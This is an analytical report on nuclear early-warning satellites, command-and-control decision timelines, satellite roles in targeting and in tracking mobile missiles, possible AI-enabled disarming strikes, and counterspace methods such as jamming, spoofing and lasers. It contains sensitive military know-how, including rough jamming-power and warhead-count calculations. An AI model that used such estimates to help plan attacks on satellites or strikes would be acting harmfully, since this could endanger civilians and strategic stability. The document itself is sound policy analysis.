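# Satellite interference, nuclear warning and the pressure to automate launch decisions

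## How do satellites warn of a nuclear attack, and how much time does the warning give?

Early-warning satellites carry infrared sensors that detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch. The United States and the Soviet Union began deploying them in the 1970s to supplement their ground radars. Russia has since built a new generation, and China, according to American accounts, has launched its own. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government that learns of it in the first minute or two has time to check the report, move its leaders and decide whether to fire back before the warheads land.

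The same three states can jam, blind or destroy one another's satellites. Some analysts fear that this interference would degrade warning of an attack, leaving leaders with less time or less clear information when deciding whether to retaliate. These analysts also fear that a state worried about losing its chance to retaliate would hand part of that decision to a machine. Assessing any of these steps requires knowing how warning works without interference.

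Warning satellites are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that detect an attack, support the decision on how to respond and transmit the order. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite estimates that American NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. All of them must meet what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule", which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never without that order. These two demands conflict most in early warning, because a sensor sensitive enough to detect every attack will sometimes give a false alarm.

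### From exhaust plume to president

Much of what the public knows about the American warning procedure comes from one document, Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page manual on missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the country's nuclear forces, issued it in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request, and *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, quotes it at length. (Peter Hayes of Nautilus is not the Peter L. Hays cited above.) Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since 2011, along with much of the equipment. Hayes argues that the basic design remains relevant, which seems likely, because the physics has not changed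 and the sensors are still of the same two kinds.

When a missile leaves a silo in Siberia, a satellite registers a bright, moving infrared source and sends the data to a relay station, such as the one near Menwith Hill in England, which passes it to a control station at Buckley in Colorado. The crew's first task, which the instruction calls detection, is to distinguish a real launch or nuclear explosion from a background that includes aurora, solar glare and interference. Crews do this often. Hayes gives six to twenty missiles as the usual count for a quiet shift at Buckley, and combatants in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day.

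In the next stage, discrimination, the crew and its computers use the launch point, heading and other characteristics to work out whether the missile could threaten North America, Hawaii, American forces or allies. In the notification stage, the system sends the result to command centres. It sends the same message by two routes, a fast one that would probably not survive an attack and a slower one that should, and a processor at the far end discards the duplicate. If the data lines fail, crews read the report out by voice. Every stage involves a trade-off between catching real events and raising false alarms. Strategic Command can adjust the balance, but according to the instruction, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated."

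An infrared satellite detects a missile only while its engines burn, which for an intercontinental missile means roughly the first three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space. Radar picks it up later in flight and measures its path, which computers use to calculate where it will come down. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, an attack should be confirmed by two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Each can then check the other for false alarms, because sunlight that triggers an infrared detector returns no radar echo and a radar fault produces no heat. Strategic Command applies the rule when it grades its own readiness. The instruction for these grades defines warning coverage as the ability to detect a launch by both methods. It rates each sensor system green only if the system covers at least 75 per cent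 of the threat area, and red if it covers less than 25 per cent.

The rule works well if false alarms from the satellites and the radars are unrelated, because they would then rarely coincide. In a declassified briefing from early in the Nixon administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group in Washington, the White House analyst Lawrence Lynn expected the new warning satellites to produce perhaps one false alarm a year. If the radars do the same and each false alarm lasts ten minutes, the chance that two unrelated alarms overlap in a given year is twenty minutes divided by the number of minutes in a year, or about one in 26,000. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas made a similar argument in another of the declassified papers and called the probability of correlated false alarms "infinitesimal". However, both sensors feed the same computers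 and command centres, where a single fault could corrupt both reports, and an adversary trying to deceive would have every reason to make the errors coincide.

Strategic Command applies a much looser standard to theatre warning, the reporting of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces or allies in a particular region. Those missiles arrive quickly, and the usual response is to take shelter or fire an interceptor, so a false alarm does little harm, but people can die if a warning comes late. Theatre commanders therefore chose what the instruction labels "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. In peacetime, an operator in the theatre system must act twice before a report goes out, for instance by pressing the release button a second time. In a crisis, the site commander may drop the second step. Strategic warning informs decisions about nuclear retaliation,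 where a false alarm could start the war that the system exists to deter, so the instruction requires it to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous.

Hayes thinks the last of those adjectives is unrealistic, even delusional, in a manual that also tells crews to plan for false reports, double reports, misidentified missiles and catastrophic failure. It is unrealistic as a description of what sensors deliver, but it makes more sense as a threshold for telling a president that an attack is under way, since it sets how much doubt the staff should remove first. No threshold can guarantee that they will remove that doubt in the time available. Regional and strategic warning have different standards, but they rely on the same infrared satellites and control station, so a fault in the satellites or the station could affect both kinds of warning at once.

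Technicians pass reports that look serious to commanders. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, assesses whether North America is under attack. Hays describes a series of secure conferences, each of which follows a script. Participants in the early conferences assess the sensor data. As the evidence gets stronger, the president and the defence secretary join a missile attack conference, and those in a final conference oversee the transmission of orders. Hays says a report from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

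Only the president can order a nuclear strike. A military aide who is always close by carries a briefcase with the war plans and communications equipment. The president confirms their identity with codes from a card and picks an option. The command centre in the Pentagon, working with Strategic Command, turns the choice into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and sends it over several radio and satellite links at once. Crews in the missile fields check that the message is genuine, and two people must act together to carry it out. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot turn back after launch.

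### Why the satellites sit so high

Nivedita Raju and Tytti Erästö explain in a 2023 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) why states normally place warning satellites in one of two orbits. A satellite in geostationary orbit circles 35,786 kilometres above the equator and keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it appears motionless from the ground. It can cover well over a third of the globe without interruption, but its coverage is weak in the far north, where its line of sight grazes the atmosphere or misses the surface.

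A highly elliptical orbit fills that gap. Its altitude ranges from as low as 600 kilometres to as high as 40,000, and when the high end lies over the northern hemisphere, the satellite spends most of its time there. By Kepler's second law, a satellite slows down as it moves away from the Earth. The top of this orbit is between six and seven times as far from the Earth's centre as the bottom, so the satellite moves between six and seven times more slowly there. One circuit takes about twelve hours. Each satellite loses sight of the north for part of its circuit, so several have to take turns to keep it in view. The Soviet Union had particular reason to favour this arrangement because its territory reached above the Arctic Circle and the main missile threats to it were in the northern hemisphere, though it also placed satellites in geostationary orbit.

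A satellite a few hundred kilometres up would get a sharper view, but it would pass over a missile field in minutes, so continuous coverage would require many satellites. The United States is developing low-orbit tracking satellites for this purpose. For now, a handful of satellites in much higher orbits can cover the world, so each one matters a great deal.

### Thirty minutes, or twelve

No public document gives a current minute-by-minute schedule, and the best available figures are half a century old. In papers published by the National Security Archive, satellites gave nearly 30 minutes' warning of an attack by Soviet intercontinental missiles, and the early northern radars gave 15. Estimates of how long the American response would take differed. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed eleven minutes for launch crews to receive, decode, authenticate and execute the order, and another four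 to decode messages and transmit the command. Bruce Blair, who served as a launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a leading critic of the system, considered the eleven-minute figure out of date and estimated that the crews needed three minutes at most.

Whether dual phenomenology works depends on how long a launch takes. If it takes fifteen minutes, a president facing a 30-minute attack must give the order by minute 15, just as the radars first confirm the attack, which leaves no time to think. If Blair is right, a launch takes about seven minutes, so the deadline moves to about minute 23, some eight minutes after radar confirmation. In 1975, analysts at RAND, a research organisation, also put the time between a president's decision and the missiles' reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. Seven looks like the better number because it comes from two separate estimates.

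A submarine can shorten the warning time by firing from close to the coast. Hays says only that such an attack would give "minutes" of warning, but the flight time can be roughly calculated. Over short distances, and ignoring air resistance, a missile on its most efficient path flies for about √(2*d*/*g*), where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For 2,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from a submarine well out in the Pacific to the missile silos in Montana, the formula gives ten and a half minutes. The curvature of the Earth and the powered climb add a minute or two, for a total of about twelve. A flatter path would be quicker but less accurate.

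The table compares the two attacks, assuming every satellite and radar is working and allowing seven minutes for the American launch. The times for satellite detection, and for radar detection of the submarine's missile, are estimates.

| Minutes after launch | Missile from another continent | Missile from a submarine 2,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engines ignite | Engines ignite |
| About 1 | Infrared satellites detect the plume | Infrared satellites detect the plume |
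| 2 to 5 | Crews identify the missile and its heading; first conferences begin | Coastal radar detects the missile at about minute 3 or 4 |
| 5 | Assessment continues | Last moment to order silo missiles out |
| 12 | Assessment continues | Warhead arrives |
| 15 | Northern radars confirm the attack | |
| 23 | Last moment to order silo missiles out | |
| 30 | Warheads arrive | |

Officials have long disagreed about whether even the longer of these intervals is enough. In 1961 Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, assured a senator that fifteen minutes was enough to assess the warning, convene the president and senior officials, send the order and launch the alert bombers and a good part of the missile force. A critic inside the Carter administration granted that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The criticism is more telling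 because it concerns the quality of a decision made that quickly, which McNamara's answer did not address.

The schedule hardly works for a submarine attack, because only a minute or two separates radar detection from the deadline. In that time someone has to find the president, explain what is happening and get an answer. A missile fired at Washington from 1,000 kilometres off the Atlantic coast would need only eight or nine minutes to arrive, and the president, who has sole authority to respond, might be in the city. Jamming and sabotage did not create this shortage of time. It already existed in 1968, when planners at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, worried that submarine missiles exploding over the silos could keep the Minuteman force from launching. They concluded that firing on warning was the best military answer but was politically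 unacceptable.

The deadlines apply to missiles in silos, whose positions an enemy knows, but not to survivable forces, mainly submarines at sea, which can retaliate after a first strike. In 1970 the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze saw three ways to deal with vulnerable silos: build a first-strike capability, adopt launch on warning, or give up land-based missiles and move entirely to sea. Successive administrations kept the silos and the option of launching their missiles before an attack arrives, which is much of the reason minutes of warning matter so much.

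### American, Russian and Chinese warning in 2026

The United States has the most complete system, centered on the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Breaking Defense, in *First Next Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025), counted six SBIRS satellites in orbit, all geostationary. Classified satellites in highly elliptical orbits carry two more infrared sensors, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the older Defense Support Program, a series that began in 1970, in September 2026.

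Their successors, the Next-Gen OPIR satellites, are late. The Space Force planned to launch the first in fiscal year 2025, but trouble with the payload and a crowded launch schedule delayed it, and on 1 October 2026 Albon described the service as still preparing to field its new architecture. In its 2027 budget request, the Space Force also proposed cancelling the programme's two polar satellites, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program*. The first launch of a separate set of warning satellites, meant for medium altitudes, has slipped from September 2026 to May 2027, according to EconoTimes in *GAO Calls for Coordinated Management of U.S. Military Space Supply Risks* (2026). The United States still has warning from space, but for now it relies on a small fleet with no older fleet to back it up.

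Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the polar routes, others in Massachusetts and California detect submarine-launched missiles, and one in North Dakota tracks objects over the Arctic. Radar coverage is weak to the south. Hays points out that the United States shut down its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from that direction. A satellite would still detect the launch, but independent confirmation from radar would be harder to get.

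American launch policy is deliberately vague. Launch on warning means launching a retaliatory strike after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive, and the war plan has included this option since the late 1970s. President Reagan signed a directive that ruled out relying on it irrevocably, but also required keeping Soviet planners highly uncertain about what the United States would do. Hays finds that it is still unclear whether the United States would launch on warning, wait for the first explosions or ride out the whole attack. The term "launch under attack" also has two meanings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff in the Cold War defined it exactly as they defined launch on warning, while Hays uses it for a launch after the first warheads have exploded.

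Russia has fewer satellites, and outsiders know much less about them. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist, uses orbital data to keep a count on the website Russian strategic nuclear forces. The changes in the count show how uncertain such estimates are. In March 2025 Podvig counted three working satellites, all in highly elliptical orbits. By late December the count was down to one working satellite out of six, NV reported in *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). Within days Podvig published a correction, and the site's *Early warning* page now lists four that may have been operational in January 2026, including one that Podvig had earlier written off. Four should be enough to cover the likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take the full planned constellation of ten.

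Those gaps matter less than they might seem to, because a network of ground radars provides much of Russia's warning. Russia had no warning satellites at all for several years after 2015, and Podvig judged in 2025 that an incomplete constellation should not cause alarm. Russia nevertheless appears to plan on launching before enemy warheads land. The National Security Archive reads remarks by President Putin in October 2018 as strong evidence of such a posture, and Raju and Erästö also count Russia among the states that maintain one. With radar alone, a Russian leader would have much less time to decide whether to launch.

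China is the least transparent of the three. It has traditionally kept its nuclear forces at low readiness and planned to retaliate after an attack, so detecting missiles early was not essential. According to the US Defense Department, China relied on ground radars until it began developing space-based warning in 2013, and by 2022 it had at least three warning satellites in orbit. The Chinese government describes them as communications satellites, but Raju and Erästö note that this does not rule out a second function. China and Russia reportedly began cooperating on early warning in 2019.

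The Defense Department's annual reports on China's military also describe a move towards launch on warning, which China calls early-warning counterstrike, and cite new missile silos as part of the evidence. The inference is reasonable, since silos are easy to find and the missiles in them are safest if they can be launched before an attack arrives, but it is still largely an American interpretation of what China builds. If it is correct, China is coming to depend on early warning, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, with a much newer set of satellites and far less public evidence of how well they work.

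## Which parts of nuclear targeting depend on satellites?

A nuclear strike on military targets involves four tasks: finding the target, guiding the weapon to it, changing targets as the war goes on, and checking what the strike destroyed. Satellites help with all four, but more with some than others. An attacker without them could still hit a missile silo on another continent, because the silo does not move and most long-range missiles carry everything they need to steer. That attacker would struggle to find a missile on a truck, however, so a state that relies on truck-mounted missiles has a reason to interfere with satellites that is unrelated to early warning.

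### Long-range missiles do not steer by GPS

The main American nuclear missiles do not navigate by GPS. The Minuteman III, the only land-based intercontinental missile in American service, uses inertial guidance. Gyroscopes hold a small platform at a fixed orientation while the missile turns around it. Accelerometers measure each push from the engines, and a computer adds up the pushes to get the missile's velocity, then adds up the velocity to get its position. The computer starts with the exact location of the silo, so it needs no outside signal. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) gives the missile's accuracy as 200 metres at a range of 13,000 kilometres.

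A ballistic missile does nearly all its steering while its engines burn. By a rough calculation, a velocity error of a few centimetres per second when they cut out is enough to move the impact point by 200 metres. Jamming satellite navigation near the target would not divert the warhead, which is no longer steering by then.

A submarine has a harder problem, because its crew does not know exactly where it is. DiTullio, a vice president at Draper, which builds the guidance for the American Trident missile, described how Trident deals with this in a 2020 interview with the naval magazine Seapower. Trident's guidance is also inertial, but it takes one sighting of a star. Before launch, the submarine's fire-control system picks a star from a catalogue and aligns the guidance platform to it. After the missile has shed its first three stages, a camera sights the star through a window in the guidance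 unit. If the star is slightly off its predicted position, the missile uses the difference to correct for the error in its assumed launch position. One star is not normally enough to fix a position, but choosing one directly over the target simplifies the geometry enough to give the same accuracy. The missile is less accurate when the sun or moon is in the way or no suitable star is available.

The confusion about GPS is understandable, because the US Navy developed satellite navigation in the 1960s for its missile submarines. Popular Science's *Satellite Navigation Was Created For Submarine Based Nuclear War* explains that the satellites were used to establish the missile's starting position. The Polaris missiles already had inertial guidance. Losing satellite navigation today might leave a submarine's crew less sure of their position, but the star sighting is meant to correct that error.

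Some nuclear weapons seem to use satellite navigation as an aid. Raju and Erästö's SIPRI paper collects reports that GLONASS, the Russian equivalent of GPS, helps to guide the Kh-101 and Kh-102 cruise missiles, the short-range Iskander, the Zircon hypersonic missile and the RS-26 intercontinental missile. Several of these can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. China's JL-3 submarine missile reportedly uses BeiDou, the Chinese system, and the American air-dropped B61-12 bomb may use GPS. The evidence for individual weapons is thin. According to one source, China's DF-41 intercontinental missile uses American GPS, which would be surprising because China blames American interference with GPS for missiles that missed their test targets in 1996. It is safer to rely on SIPRI's general conclusion that Russia, China and the United States are each unlikely to make a nuclear weapon depend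 entirely on signals that an enemy can jam.

Jamming would impair conventional weapons more than nuclear ones. A conventional bomb or cruise missile has to land within metres of its target, and American forces rely heavily on satellite navigation to achieve that. A state therefore has more to gain from jamming GPS if it fears conventional strikes on its nuclear forces than if it fears nuclear strikes.

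### New targets and damage reports

Trident crews load their aim points from optical disks, along with the star catalogue and weather files for the targets. A launch order specifies which of the stored points to use, and the crew routinely checks which are within range. DiTullio told Seapower that future crews should be able to adapt to changing targets without loading data from land. American planning is also moving toward more flexible targeting. Saltini and colleagues describe "adaptive targeting", in which staff, perhaps with help from AI, keep reordering the target list as new intelligence arrives and send the changes to the forces.

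That kind of flexibility needs good communications as well as fresh imagery. If an enemy jammed the communications satellites, submarines could still receive messages from very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten sites around the world, whose signals penetrate seawater. But these links are one-way and carry little data, so they are adequate for ordering a submarine to carry out a stored plan but poor for sending a new one. A nuclear power that lost the use of its satellites would therefore have to rely more on plans it made before the war.

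GPS satellites do have a role in the last task, assessing damage. They carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, as early-warning satellites do, and SIPRI reports suggestions that GLONASS satellites do too. Surveillance satellites and aircraft then photograph the results. Jamming GPS receivers on the ground would not affect the explosion sensors, but destroying the satellites would. Without the sensor data or photographs, commanders would not know which warheads had arrived, and would have to fire again at silos that might already be destroyed or leave some that might be intact. This is a serious loss for a state trying to destroy an enemy's arsenal in several waves, but a minor one for a state retaliating against fixed targets.

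### Finding a missile that moves

The United States and Russia have used satellites to photograph each other's missile sites since the Cold War. Silos don't move, so an attacker can target one using a year-old photograph nearly as well as a new one. Without satellites, it would be harder to notice new silos or to tell whether old ones were still in use, but an attacker could still target the known ones. The same is true of submarine ports, bomber bases and the garrisons where mobile launchers park in peacetime.

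A launcher on the road is different, because each sighting starts to go out of date at once. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up takes an hour and three quarters to circle the Earth. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can cover up to 70 kilometres. The Earth also turns, so the satellite may not pass close enough to detect the launcher again.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how many warheads an attacker would need to destroy a mobile launcher. Warheads fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away arrive in 14 minutes. By then the launcher is somewhere inside a circle whose radius, *R*, is its speed multiplied by the time since the last sighting. China had about 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre, so the circle contains 0.17π*R*² kilometres of road. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher up to 2.875 kilometres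 away, and so covers 5.75 kilometres of road. The number of warheads needed is therefore 0.17π*R*² divided by 5.75. Li assumed that the attacker knew the launcher's position at the moment of firing. The table extends the calculation to older sightings, for a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour.

| Age of the last sighting when the attacker fires | Distance driven when the warheads arrive | Warheads needed for one launcher |
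|---|---|---|
| None | 9 km | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 16 km | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 29 km | 80 |
| 60 minutes | 49 km | about 230 |
| 105 minutes (one orbit) | 79 km | about 580 |

These figures slightly overstate how hard the launcher is to hit, since roads bend and a driver cannot go equally far in every direction. In an area dense with roads, the numbers would roughly double. Most importantly, they grow with the square of the time the launcher has to move. Against the twenty launchers Li assumed for China, an attacker with perfect tracking would need about 160 warheads, which the United States could easily spare. With sightings an hour old, it would need over 4,500, more than the 3,000 or so that Li counted on American long-range missiles. Mobility alone does not protect a small force, as Li concluded, but it does when the attacker's surveillance has gaps.

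Keeping gaps in coverage short requires many satellites, and they need radar to see at night and through cloud. One kind of space radar detects vehicles by their motion, because waves reflected from a truck moving towards or away from the satellite come back at a slightly different frequency. It cannot detect a truck that has stopped. Roadside obstacles can also hide a launcher. Li calculated that a three-storey building three metres from the launcher blocks the radar unless the satellite is more than 51 degrees above the horizon, while above 70 degrees the echo from the ground swamps the receiver. The radar can therefore detect the launcher from roughly a quarter of the viewing angles, and from almost none if there are trees on both sides of the road.

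In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated whole satellite constellations and reached a similar conclusion. Tracking mobile launchers would require 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and the other side could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available.

The number of satellites is no longer much of an obstacle. The National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy-satellite agency, now has hundreds in low orbit, and Machi (2026) reported in *NRO Confirms Its LEO-Based Constellation Supports GMTI Mission* that they support tracking moving targets on the ground. Satellites built specifically for that job could start launching in 2028, according to Breaking Defense (2025). China has more than 510 satellites capable of surveillance, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). Neither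 country has published how often its satellites can look at a given stretch of road, which matters more than how many it has. The American satellites are partly a replacement for a retired radar aircraft that watched battlefields, but a Russian or Chinese planner can hardly assume that the United States will use them only for that purpose.

### Why Russia points lasers at the sky

If frequent satellite observations help an attacker, the launchers' owner benefits from interrupting them. In the table, lengthening the gap between observations from ten minutes to an hour raises the cost of destroying one launcher almost tenfold. Russia's Peresvet, a truck-mounted laser that President Putin announced in 2018, appears to serve this purpose. Hendrickx, in *Peresvet* (2020), pieced together the laser's role from satellite images, court records and procurement documents.

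Amateur researchers first found the Peresvet laser's distinctive shelters at the bases of road-mobile intercontinental missiles, including those near Teykovo, Yoshkar-Ola and Novosibirsk. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, then confirmed that the laser's task was to "conceal the movements" of mobile missiles, and the defence minister announced that it had become operational with five missile divisions on 1 December 2019. The most direct evidence of its purpose comes from court papers in a lawsuit between the defence ministry and the laser's developer. They describe a mobile system to suppress "electro-optical reconnaissance satellites" and civilian imaging satellites with military uses, all of which fly fairly low. Peresvet is probably not a weapon against missile warning, because most early-warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, where they would be much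 harder to affect.

It is much less clear how well the laser works. A Russian specialist quoted in Al Jundi's *Russian Laser Technology Obscures Satellite Vision* said it reaches altitudes of 200 to 1,100 kilometres and protects an area 180 kilometres in radius. A launcher driving straight out from the centre at 40 kilometres an hour would leave that area in four and a half hours unless the laser moved with it. The laser also targets cameras, so it would not stop a radar satellite. As American surveillance shifts towards radar, Russia would need to add jamming, or attacks on the satellites themselves, to get the same protection. FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Russian planners have thought seriously about denying low orbit altogether in a nuclear conflict, and traces part of the Soviet anti-satellite effort to the same wish to protect the deterrent.

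Mobile launchers in garrison are easy to find, so hiding them from satellites does little good until they drive out, which Russia and China would have them do mainly in a crisis. Hendrickx notes that blinding satellites at that moment would suit both a country expecting an attack on its missiles and a country about to launch a first strike.

### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

A disarming strike would destroy so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the surviving weapons could not do unacceptable damage in return. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that better technology was already eroding states' ability to hide and protect their weapons. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (pimpale, 2026) proposes that by the mid-2030s AI could make surveillance constellations, accurate missiles and missile defences cheap enough to build on the necessary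 scale.

On this account, the most feasible version is a surprise attack in peacetime, when mobile launchers would be in their garrisons and the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from close to the coast could land before leaders had decided how to respond. Interceptors would be used against any missiles that survived. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success by pimpale's figures, and the plan calls for about 100,000 more in space.

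If anything, the AI part of this forecast looks too slow. It predicts that AI will complete software tasks that take people several days in the early 2030s, but the best systems in late 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The rest is harder to speed up, because someone still has to manufacture, launch and test 100,000 interceptors, and pimpale accepts that experiments would at some point limit the pace. A rival would have years to notice, and could thwart a surprise attack in peacetime at modest cost by keeping some launchers on the road and more submarines at sea.

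Once launchers disperse, the attacker has to track them again. AI should help a good deal with sorting images and combining radar with photographs, and The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* (2026) argues that this combination makes older methods of concealment much less effective. It still cannot reveal a truck inside a tunnel, and it depends on data links that an enemy could jam. Even a few minutes of interruption would be a serious problem, for the reasons given in the table.

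The required success rate is perhaps the greatest difficulty. If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently, it would miss five on average, and its chance of destroying all 100 would be about one in 170. At 99 per cent, there would still be a 63 per cent chance that at least one survived. Missile defence is meant to intercept the missiles that surviving launchers fire, which is why pimpale's scheme relies on it so heavily.

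Submarines are even harder to find. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes them as small metal tubes scattered hundreds of feet down across a vast ocean. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired general John Shanahan takes the possibility of finding them more seriously, warning that AI able to locate them reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate. No public evidence shows that any country can reliably locate submarines today, and without that ability a disarming strike on the United States or Russia is not feasible.

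China has more reason to fear a disarming strike than Russia or America, since it has fewer weapons and a shorter record of submarine patrols. But no government can test a rival's tracking system from the outside. It can count the satellites overhead and guess how old their latest image is, and a cautious planner will assume the image is recent. Fear of a disarming strike can therefore grow well before a rival is able to carry one out, and so can the temptation to blind the rival's satellites as soon as the launchers leave their garrisons.

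## How can a satellite be jammed, blinded or destroyed?

A government can disrupt or destroy a rival's satellites by methods ranging from a radio transmitter on a truck to a nuclear explosion in space. Counterspace capabilities are means of disrupting, degrading, deceiving or destroying a space system, including its ground stations and radio links. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* surveys the public evidence on 13 countries that are developing them. It finds that armed forces have used only non-destructive ones in active conflicts. The report covers events up to 28 February 2026, and the U.S. Space Force fact sheet of July 2026 lists no destructive attack after that date.

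The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) concentrates on what rivals could do next. It released the third edition of its *Challenges to Security in Space* in October 2026, according to *Space Warfare and New Worries* (David, 2026). The agency judges that China and Russia are developing "a formidable spectrum of offensive capabilities", as quoted in *DIA's Challenges to Security in Space 2026* (Karabashian, 2026), an article for a satellite company with an interest in the subject. The DIA arranges these capabilities on a scale from reversible interference to permanent destruction. The table uses a similar scale and adds how far anyone is publicly known to have gone.

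| Method | Is the effect reversible? | Can the victim identify the attacker? | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Yes | Sometimes; it can resemble accidental interference | Used in war |
| Spoofing | Yes | Sometimes; the victim may not notice at first | Used in war |
| Laser | Dazzling is; a burnt detector is not | Usually, if the laser is on the ground | Russia and China have ground-based lasers |
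| Interceptor launched from Earth | No | Yes | Four countries have destroyed their own satellites in tests |
| Weapon in orbit | Depends on the weapon | The owner is usually known, but the intent may not be | Tested |
| Nuclear explosion | No | Probably, since few states could do it | Tested until 1962; Russia's new weapon is known only from intelligence |

### How one watt can drown out a satellite

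Jamming means overwhelming a radio signal with noise so that the receiver cannot use it. It works because radio signals weaken quickly with distance. If a transmitter of power *P* radiates equally in all directions, the power crossing each square metre at distance *r* is *P*/(4π*r*²), so doubling the distance cuts the signal's strength to a quarter.

A GPS satellite orbits about 20,200 kilometres up. Its antenna concentrates the signal on the Earth, making it as strong there as the signal from a transmitter of about 500 watts radiating in all directions, but only about a tenth of a trillionth of a watt reaches each square metre of ground. A one-watt jammer ten kilometres from the receiver has a five-hundredth of the 500-watt transmitter's power but is 2,020 times closer than the satellite. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, the jammer's noise arrives about 8,000 times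 stronger than the satellite's signal (2,020² ÷ 500). From 100 kilometres away, it would still be about 80 times stronger.

Real jammers are less effective than this. A GPS receiver searches for a known code, which it can extract from noise much stronger than the signal, and hills and the curvature of the Earth block some of the jamming. These protections reduce the area that a cheap transmitter can affect, but they don't eliminate it.

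Downlink jamming targets the receiver on the ground. It would be much harder to use against a warning satellite, which sends its data to a few ground stations with large dishes. The dishes point at the satellite and pick up little from the side, so a jammer would have to get close to or above a guarded site in Colorado or the north of England. If it succeeded, the satellite's infrared sensor would keep working, but that station would lose the data until the jamming stopped.

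Uplink jamming targets the receiver on the satellite. The jammer has no distance advantage over the legitimate ground station, since both are about 36,000 kilometres from a geostationary satellite. It has to compete on power and dish size, though it can do so from almost anywhere in the satellite's view. The uplink to a warning satellite carries commands, so jamming it would not immediately stop missile reports. Communications satellites are more exposed because many simply retransmit what they receive, so noise on the uplink reaches everyone using that channel. According to the Space Force, China may be developing jammers against the US military's most heavily protected satellite links, which use extremely high frequencies. The United States relies on these links to send nuclear orders by satellite.

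A jammer could also be in orbit. Burke (2023), in *Is Military Space-Based Jamming Normal?*, found Chinese military researchers describing an experimental spacecraft for practising interference between satellites from geosynchronous orbit. The researchers named communications satellites as the target. They also appeared to believe that the United States and Russia already had jammers in space. That belief may be wrong, but it helps explain why China would want one.

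The evidence of jamming is strongest for Russia. According to the Secure World Foundation, cited in Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises*, Russia has gained jamming experience in its current military campaigns and from protecting important sites at home. Iran has persistently interfered with commercial satellite signals and Starlink terminals, and North Korea has jammed GPS over limited areas. The Space Force says China regularly practises jamming in exercises, but the foundation found no public evidence that China has jammed satellites in a military operation. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) reported that adversaries are using jammers against American satellites and said it expects disruptive attacks to become normal in crises.

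Jamming is attractive partly because it stops when the transmitter is switched off, and partly because the victim may struggle to prove it was deliberate, since satellite operators often interfere with one another by accident. A powerful jammer on the ground can be located, but this takes time, and Burke describes attribution as a perennial problem.

Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. A navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false signal that shifts one arrival time by a microsecond changes the calculated distance to that satellite by 300 metres. Anyone can imitate civilian GPS signals because their format is published, but the military signals are encrypted. Spoofing can do more harm than jamming because the receiver still appears to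 be working. Spoofing would have little effect on a warning satellite's infrared sensor, though it could disturb the timing that ground equipment takes from GPS. Inserting a false missile into the warning data would require breaking into the satellite's links or computers.

### What distance does to a laser

A laser attacks the sensor directly. The satellite's telescope, which gathers faint light from the Earth, also focuses the beam on the detector. At moderate power, the beam swamps the part of the image around its source until the laser stops. Analysts call this dazzling. At higher power, the beam heats the detector enough to damage it permanently, and an even more powerful laser could damage the satellite's body.

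A laser beam spreads with distance, even with perfect optics. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a beam from a mirror one metre across would be a little over a metre wide at 500 kilometres and nearly 90 metres wide at 36,000 kilometres. At the greater distance, the light would be about 5,000 times less intense because it would cover about 5,000 times the area. Air turbulence spreads the beam further. Because of this spreading, Russia's Peresvet laser is probably no threat to warning satellites.

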